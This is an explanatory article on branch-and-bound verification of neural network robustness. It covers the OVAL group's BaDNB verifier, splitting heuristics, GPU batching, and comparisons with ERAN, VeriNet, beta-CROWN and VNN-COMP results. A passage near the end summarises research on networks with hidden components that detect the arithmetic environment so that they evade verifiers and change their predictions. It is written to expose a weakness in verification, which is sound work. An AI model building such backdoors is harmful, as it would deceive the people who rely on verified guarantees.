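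A better first split would have avoided the extra work. If the verifier splits the unit that outputs $b$, then $b$ equals $x$ in one half and 0 in the other. The other unit remains ambiguous, but the constraints $a \ge x$ and $a \ge 0$ are enough to give a lower bound of 0.25 in both halves. Both biases are zero, so BaBSR's scores equal $t$, which is 0.5 for the unit that outputs $b$ and 0 for the other. BaBSR would therefore choose this split, and so would FSB. A good splitting rule can thus make up for some of the tightness lost by computing limits only at the root.

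De Palma and colleagues tested these changes with FSB and the proximal solver. The last row adds the adaptive number of iterations and is the complete BaDNB. Parentheses again show the average number of subproblems.

| Intermediate bounds | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval and Wong-Kolter, updated | 527 s (94,959) | 246 s (21,429) | 31 s (1,704) |
| CROWN and Wong-Kolter, updated | 385 s (56,824) | 248 s (15,750) | 18 s (490) |
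| CROWN and Wong-Kolter, root only | 329 s (97,219) | 230 s (43,953) | 11.4 s (534) |
| Root only, adaptive iterations | 309 s (38,497) | 166 s (11,259) | 10.5 s (368) |

CROWN's tighter bounds reduced the number of subproblems on all three networks. The average time on Wide rose slightly, from 246 to 248 seconds, although De Palma and colleagues write that the tighter bounds reduced the time on all three.

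The effect of the root-only choice is clearest on Deep because none of its properties timed out. The verifier needed 9% more subproblems, but each took about 21 milliseconds instead of 37, so the total time fell by more than a third. On Wide the average time fell by only 7%, but timeouts again hide most of the change. The properties it settled took about 15 seconds on average instead of 34. The subproblem counts for Base and Wide are harder to interpret because a faster verifier gets through more subproblems in the hour before a timeout.

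### More iterations when splitting yields less

A verifier can improve a weak lower bound by splitting the subproblem or by running the dual solver for longer. Both have diminishing returns, since the solver's first iterations raise the bound most and splits deep in the tree usually raise it less than splits near the root. A fixed number of iterations will therefore be too many in some parts of the search or too few in others.

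BaDNB starts with a cheap setting and keeps a running average of how much splitting has raised the bound. For a subproblem $p$ with lower bound $L(p)$ and parent $p'$, the average is

$$i(p) = \alpha\,\big(L(p) - L(p')\big) + (1 - \alpha)\, i(p'),$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the latest split. The verifier also measures how much the next higher number of iterations would raise the bound on one test subproblem, the first that it reaches at depth four in the tree. It multiplies this gain by the ratio of the two running times, cheaper over dearer. When $i(p)$ for the subproblem with the lowest bound in the current batch falls below the result, the verifier moves to the higher setting.

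Suppose doubling the iterations doubles the time and raises the test bound by 0.02. The verifier then switches once the average gain from a split drops below 0.01.

This rule reduced the average time by 6% on Base and 8% on Deep. De Palma and colleagues report a further 40% reduction on Wide, but the times in their tables, 230.30 and 165.54 seconds, give 28%. The 40% may come from the older time being 1.39 times the newer one. The whole 65-second gain on Wide is due to two of the 100 properties. Timeouts fell from six to four, which alone lowered the average by up to 72 seconds.

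### Looking for counterexamples

BaBSR tests the input from Gurobi's optimal solution as a possible counterexample. BaDNB usually stops its solver before the optimum, so it tests the last input the solver produced while computing the lower bound. This test takes only one forward pass, but the input may not be close to the worst case.

The OVAL test set is a weak test of how well this works, because it contains no property that BaBSR had disproved. The code that OVAL later released searches for counterexamples with an adversarial attack, an algorithm that changes the input step by step to make the network fail.

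### Hundreds of subproblems at once

A GPU is fast only when it can do the same operation on a lot of data at once. Neural network training does this by processing images in batches, and BaDNB batches subproblems in the same way. In each round it takes the $B$ open subproblems with the lowest lower bounds, where $B$ was between 100 and 1,600 depending on the experiment. It chooses a split for each, carries out all the splits, and then bounds the $2B$ children together. Children whose lower bounds are still negative are added to the open subproblems.

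The solver's convolution routines can handle a whole batch of children at once because every child has the same network and differs only in its limits and multipliers. The GPU can also compute the intermediate bounds within a layer in parallel, since the limits of different units do not depend on one another. In the configurations that updated these limits after each split, the GPU computed up to 45,000 bounds at once.

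BaBSR always takes the subproblem with the lowest bound first, and taking many subproblems at a time departs from that strict order. This wastes almost no computation if the property is true, because the verifier has to close every open subproblem eventually. If the property is false, however, the verifier may split hundreds of subproblems that contain no counterexample in the round before it finds one.

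Batching also gives little speedup on short searches. The search begins with one subproblem, and even if no child closes, it takes seven rounds of splitting to produce more than 100. On Deep, BaDNB needed only 368 subproblems on average, so many of its batches must have been partly empty. This is probably part of the reason a subproblem took about 29 milliseconds on Deep and 8 on Base. Deep's additional layers also make each bound slower to compute.

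## How did it compare with other verifiers, and what became of the OVAL framework?

BaDNB was much faster than BaBSR, but the two share most of their design. For an outside comparison, De Palma and colleagues used ERAN, a toolbox from ETH Zurich that encloses each layer's possible values in simple geometric shapes and combines this with linear and mixed-integer programming. They also gave Gurobi the whole problem as a mixed-integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for the state of each ambiguous ReLU. The table shows average times on the OVAL test set, with the share of timeouts in parentheses.

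| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaDNB, GPU | 309 s (7%) | 166 s (4%) | 10.5 s (0%) |
| ERAN, 14 processor cores | 806 s (5%) | 632 s (9%) | 546 s (0%) |
| Mixed-integer program, six cores | 2,582 s (57%) | 1,703 s (38%) | 1,831 s (25%) |

According to the paper's abstract, BaDNB cut average times "by factors up to 50", which fits the ratio of 52 between ERAN's and BaDNB's averages on Deep. The ratios are only 2.6 on Base and 3.8 on Wide, but they are much larger when timeouts are excluded. On Base, seven timeouts account for 252 seconds of BaDNB's 309-second average. BaDNB took about 62 seconds on average for the properties it settled, and ERAN took about 660 for those it settled. On Wide, the corresponding averages are 22 and 339 seconds.

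BaDNB's advantage over ERAN is much smaller in properties settled than in running time. Within the one-hour limit, BaDNB settled 289 of the 300 properties and ERAN settled 286, though ERAN settled two more than BaDNB on Base.

The two verifiers also ran on different machines, and ERAN had no GPU, so the ratios combine the effects of algorithm and hardware. De Palma and colleagues took ERAN's results from the first International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held in 2020. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes the first as a friendly competition in which participants tested their own tools and reported the results. Lu and Kumar had also tuned the radii to be hard for BaBSR. This may put BaDNB at a disadvantage, since it uses the same relaxation, but the results don't show by how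 much.

### Two larger networks

A second set of properties avoids that tuning. It uses two CIFAR-10 networks trained with COLT, Mislav Balunovic and Martin Vechev's method for training robust networks. One has 16,643 activations and the other 49,411, compared with 6,756 for Deep. De Palma and colleagues took the first 100 test images and removed those that the network misclassified, which left 82 properties for the smaller network and 56 for the larger. They fixed the radius at the value used in training, 2/255 for the smaller network and 8/255 for the larger. Each property covers all nine wrong labels, so a proof means that no change within the radius can alter the classification.

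Two more rival verifiers from the 2020 competition had results on these networks. VeriNet, from Imperial College London, uses branch and bound with its own splitting rule. The other, nnenum, combines quickly computed bounds and linear programs with an enumeration of the possible ReLU states.

| Verifier | Time limit | 2/255 network | 8/255 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaDNB | 1 hour | 211 s (4.9%) | 667 s (14.3%) |
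| BaBSR with the proximal solver | 1 hour | 842 s (22.0%) | 1,249 s (33.9%) |
| BaBSR with Gurobi | 1 hour | 1,314 s (25.6%) | 1,461 s (35.7%) |
| VeriNet | 5 minutes | 846 s (23.2%) | 1,225 s (33.9%) |
| nnenum | 5 minutes | 1,081 s (29.3%) | 1,431 s (39.3%) |
| ERAN | 5 minutes | 1,137 s (28.0%) | 1,542 s (41.1%) |

The last three rows are misleading. The competition stopped these verifiers after five minutes, but De Palma and colleagues counted each timeout as an hour, as they did for their own runs. VeriNet's 19 timeouts on the smaller network account for 834 of its 846 seconds. If each had counted as five minutes, the average would have been about 81 seconds. The timeout rates aren't comparable either, because BaDNB had twelve times as long to finish.

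The published averages allow a rough comparison at five minutes, which was VeriNet's time limit. On the smaller network, BaDNB spent about 2,900 seconds in total on the 78 properties it settled, so at most nine of them can have taken more than five minutes. It therefore settled at least 69 properties within the limit, while VeriNet settled 63. On the larger network, the same calculation shows only that BaDNB settled at least 20 within the limit, while VeriNet settled 37, so the averages don't show which was better.

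The comparison with BaBSR using the proximal solver is fairer, because both ran on the same type of GPU with the same time limit. BaDNB was four times as fast on the smaller network and almost twice as fast on the larger one. FSB and the other changes to the search therefore also help on networks several times larger than those in the OVAL test set and at radii that nobody had tuned to BaBSR.

### The oval-bab release

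The OVAL research group published its code as oval-bab, a PyTorch package that can run a full branch-and-bound search or just compute bounds. It contains nearly every bounding method discussed so far, including interval bounds, CROWN, Wong-Kolter, the older dual, both solvers for the Lagrangian decomposition, and Gurobi. The user selects a method in a configuration file and can combine a fast one with a tighter one. For splitting, the package offers BaBSR's score, FSB and a rule that splits the input ranges. It doesn't include the graph network that Lu and Kumar trained to choose splits.

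An input network must be a single chain of linear layers and ReLUs, which excludes residual networks, where some connections skip layers. Users can load a network from a file in the standard ONNX format or pass it as a list of PyTorch layers.

De Palma, Florian Jaeckle and Kumar entered this framework in the 2021 competition. The entry kept FSB and subproblem batching but didn't use the proximal solver. It took its bounds from two newer methods, beta-CROWN and Active Set, and switched between them depending on how hard the property was.

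*Beta-CROWN*, by another team (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), addresses a weakness of CROWN in branch and bound. After a split, CROWN can treat the split ReLU as linear, but it does not account for the inputs that the split rules out. Beta-CROWN attaches a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$ to each split. It subtracts $\beta\hat{x}$ from the function being minimised if the subproblem requires $\hat{x} \ge 0$, and adds $\beta\hat{x}$ if it requires $\hat{x} \le 0$. This term never raises the function inside the subproblem, so the minimum of the new function over the whole input box is a valid lower bound for the subproblem for any $\beta \ge 0$.

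The two-unit network with $y = 0.25 + a - b$ shows the effect. Suppose the verifier splits the unit that outputs $a$ and keeps the old limits of $-1$ and 1 for the other unit. In the half with $x \ge 0$, $a = x$ and $b$ is at most $(x+1)/2$, so CROWN minimises

$$0.25 + x - \frac{x+1}{2} = -0.25 + \frac{x}{2}.$$

It minimises over all of $[-1, 1]$, including the excluded negative values, and gets $-0.75$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the method subtracts $x/2$, which leaves $-0.25$ for every $x$. This is the best bound the triangle relaxation can give for that half with those limits.

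The method also lets the slope of each ambiguous ReLU's lower line vary from 0 to 1, and optimises the slopes and multipliers together by gradient ascent. Wang and colleagues proved that, for fixed intermediate bounds, the best slopes and multipliers give the optimum of the linear program. Beta-CROWN and the proximal solver therefore have the same limit but differ in how fast they approach it. Beta-CROWN can exceed this limit if it also optimises the intermediate bounds.

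Active Set, by De Palma and co-authors including Kumar, uses a relaxation by Ross Anderson and colleagues that is tighter than the triangle. The triangle considers only a ReLU's own input, while the tighter relaxation treats the ReLU together with the linear step before it, which takes exponentially many constraints per unit. Active Set works with a small selection of these constraints and adds more as they become useful. Each subproblem takes longer to solve, but fewer of them are needed. In the results that Wang and colleagues collected for the OVAL test set, BaBSR with Active Set averaged about 12,000 subproblems on Base, while BaDNB averaged about 38,000. Both took 166 seconds on Wide, but BaBSR with Active Set took 190 seconds on Deep, while BaDNB took 10.5.

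### The 2021 competition

In 2021 the organisers ran all the tools themselves on cloud machines of equal cost. A tool usually earned ten points for each correct answer, plus up to two for speed, and lost 100 for each wrong one. On each of the eight benchmarks that counted, its score was its points as a percentage of the best tool's, so the maximum total was 800.

α,β-CROWN, the verifier built on beta-CROWN, won with just over 779 points, and VeriNet came second with just over 700. OVAL and ERAN shared third place because their order depended on how the organisers corrected for start-up time. ERAN took longer to start on a GPU than on ordinary processors. With a single correction for both modes, OVAL had 582.0 points and ERAN 581.1. With a separate correction for each mode, OVAL had 581.8 and ERAN 643.4.

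OVAL trailed the winner, α,β-CROWN, by 198 points, mainly because it didn't support some kinds of network. It scored nothing on the residual networks, which it couldn't load, and only 36.9% on a benchmark where half the properties concern a network with sigmoid units, whose smooth curve the framework doesn't handle. α,β-CROWN scored 100% on both benchmarks, which together account for 163 points of the gap.

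OVAL did much better on convolutional ReLU networks. Its team had proposed one of the benchmarks, oval21, which uses Base, Wide and Deep again but no longer depends on BaBSR. For each of 30 images, the team searched for the largest radius at which an adversarial attack failed and the smallest at which bounds from the triangle relaxation failed to prove robustness. It then chose a radius two thirds of the way from the lower value to the higher. The properties cover all nine wrong labels, and each had a time limit of 12 minutes.

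OVAL came first on oval21, although it and α,β-CROWN each settled 14 of the 30 properties. Speed bonuses decided the order there and on cifar2020, an unscored benchmark with both COLT networks and a third, larger one. On cifar2020, OVAL settled 187 properties, α,β-CROWN 190, VeriNet 181 and ERAN 150. These results compare OVAL with VeriNet better than the 2021 paper does, because both tools had five minutes per property and hardware of equal cost. The gap between the two was small even though OVAL now used newer bounds, but VeriNet had also changed since 2020. Bak and colleagues counted none of OVAL's answers as incorrect.

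### Faster bounds with the same splitting rule

The beta-CROWN paper contains the most direct comparison between BaDNB and its successor. Wang and colleagues ran their verifier on the OVAL test set with both BaBSR's score and FSB. They copied BaDNB's times from the paper by De Palma and colleagues, so hardware may explain part of the difference in running times.

| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
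|---|---|---|---|
| BaDNB | 309 s (7%) | 166 s (4%) | 10.5 s (0%) |
| Beta-CROWN with BaBSR's score | 226 s (6%) | 118 s (3%) | 6.1 s (0%) |
| Beta-CROWN with FSB | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) | 5.7 s (0%) |

Even with the older splitting rule, Beta-CROWN was faster than BaDNB. With FSB, it processed about 208,000 subproblems per property on Base, more than five times as many as BaDNB, but each took about 0.6 milliseconds instead of 8. The split multipliers tighten CROWN's bounds, which were too loose on their own, and each pass still takes little compute, so a solver for the decomposition was no longer the obvious choice.

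The same table contains another group's test results for FSB. FSB halved the average time on Base and cut it by a third on Wide. Nearly all of this gain came from four properties, three on Base and one on Wide, that no longer timed out, so FSB mattered most on the hardest properties. α,β-CROWN still uses FSB, which has therefore outlasted BaDNB's bounds.

α,β-CROWN has since added cutting planes, which are extra constraints that tighten a relaxation without excluding anything the real network can do. De Palma and colleagues had looked in a similar direction in 2021, when they suggested applying Lagrangian decomposition to relaxations tighter than the triangle.

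OVAL has dropped out of the recent competitions. It is not among the seven tools ranked by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, or the thirteen listed by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN won both years. In 2026 it scored 2,344.0 points in the main track, just ahead of a newcomer, Vibecheck, with 2,278.6. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, a competition organiser, made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It too runs branch and bound on a GPU. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools still combine branch and bound with fast linear bounds on a GPU.

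Some of the group's work remains in the 2026 benchmarks. The Relusplitter benchmark takes properties from oval21 and three other collections and makes them harder by rewriting each network so that some ReLUs with a fixed state become ambiguous, without changing the function the network computes. Another benchmark uses six networks trained with MTL-IBP, a certified training method that De Palma, Kumar and four co-authors published in 2024. Certified training tries to produce networks whose robustness is easier to prove. α,β-CROWN still failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 properties of these networks within 1,000 seconds each, and it timed out on 14% of the properties of one network.

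### What rounding does to the guarantee

All these verifiers treat a network as if it computed with real numbers, but computers round their results. In single precision, the usual 32-bit format, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ comes out as 0 because the format can't represent $2^{24} + 1$. In double precision the result is 1.

Rounding can affect a proof because the verifier's own bounds may be slightly wrong. A search that closes a subproblem whenever the computed bound is above zero could close one whose exact bound is just below zero. Of the twelve tools in the 2021 competition, only ERAN used arithmetic that accounts for every rounding error, and even ERAN did not use it in its linear programming solver. According to Bak and colleagues, such arithmetic can be up to 64 times slower than ordinary 32-bit computation. OVAL used ordinary 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, depending on the network.

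Second, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a bound that is correct for a network computed in exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network. The result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions, which can vary with the hardware and software, and even from run to run. More precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because the verifier would still be bounding the exact network.

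To show how large the difference can be, Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden components that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic. Such a network behaves well in exact arithmetic but can change its predictions in a chosen environment. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. The attacker must be able to tamper with the network and know where it will run, so the attack doesn't show that ordinary networks often behave this way. For a network nobody has tampered with, the more likely problem is a proof with a margin so small that rounding could reverse it.

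One alternative is to verify the program code that runs the network, including its rounding. For example, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic, decreases in places when computed with 32-bit numbers. But general software verifiers scale poorly to large networks, while the best specialised tools can handle some networks with more than a million units. Szász and colleagues point to fixed-point arithmetic as another option, because its rounding errors can be bounded in advance.

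Rounding also makes counterexamples uncertain. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that exceeded the stated limits within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for disproving it. In 2026 the organisers required every input to lie exactly within the limits and recomputed the output with one fixed version of a standard program. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool still received full points, but its answer no longer counted against a tool that had proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the verdict reproducible but doesn't settle borderline cases for other implementations. In the longer term, they want to require a proof that others can check whenever a tool reports that a property is true.
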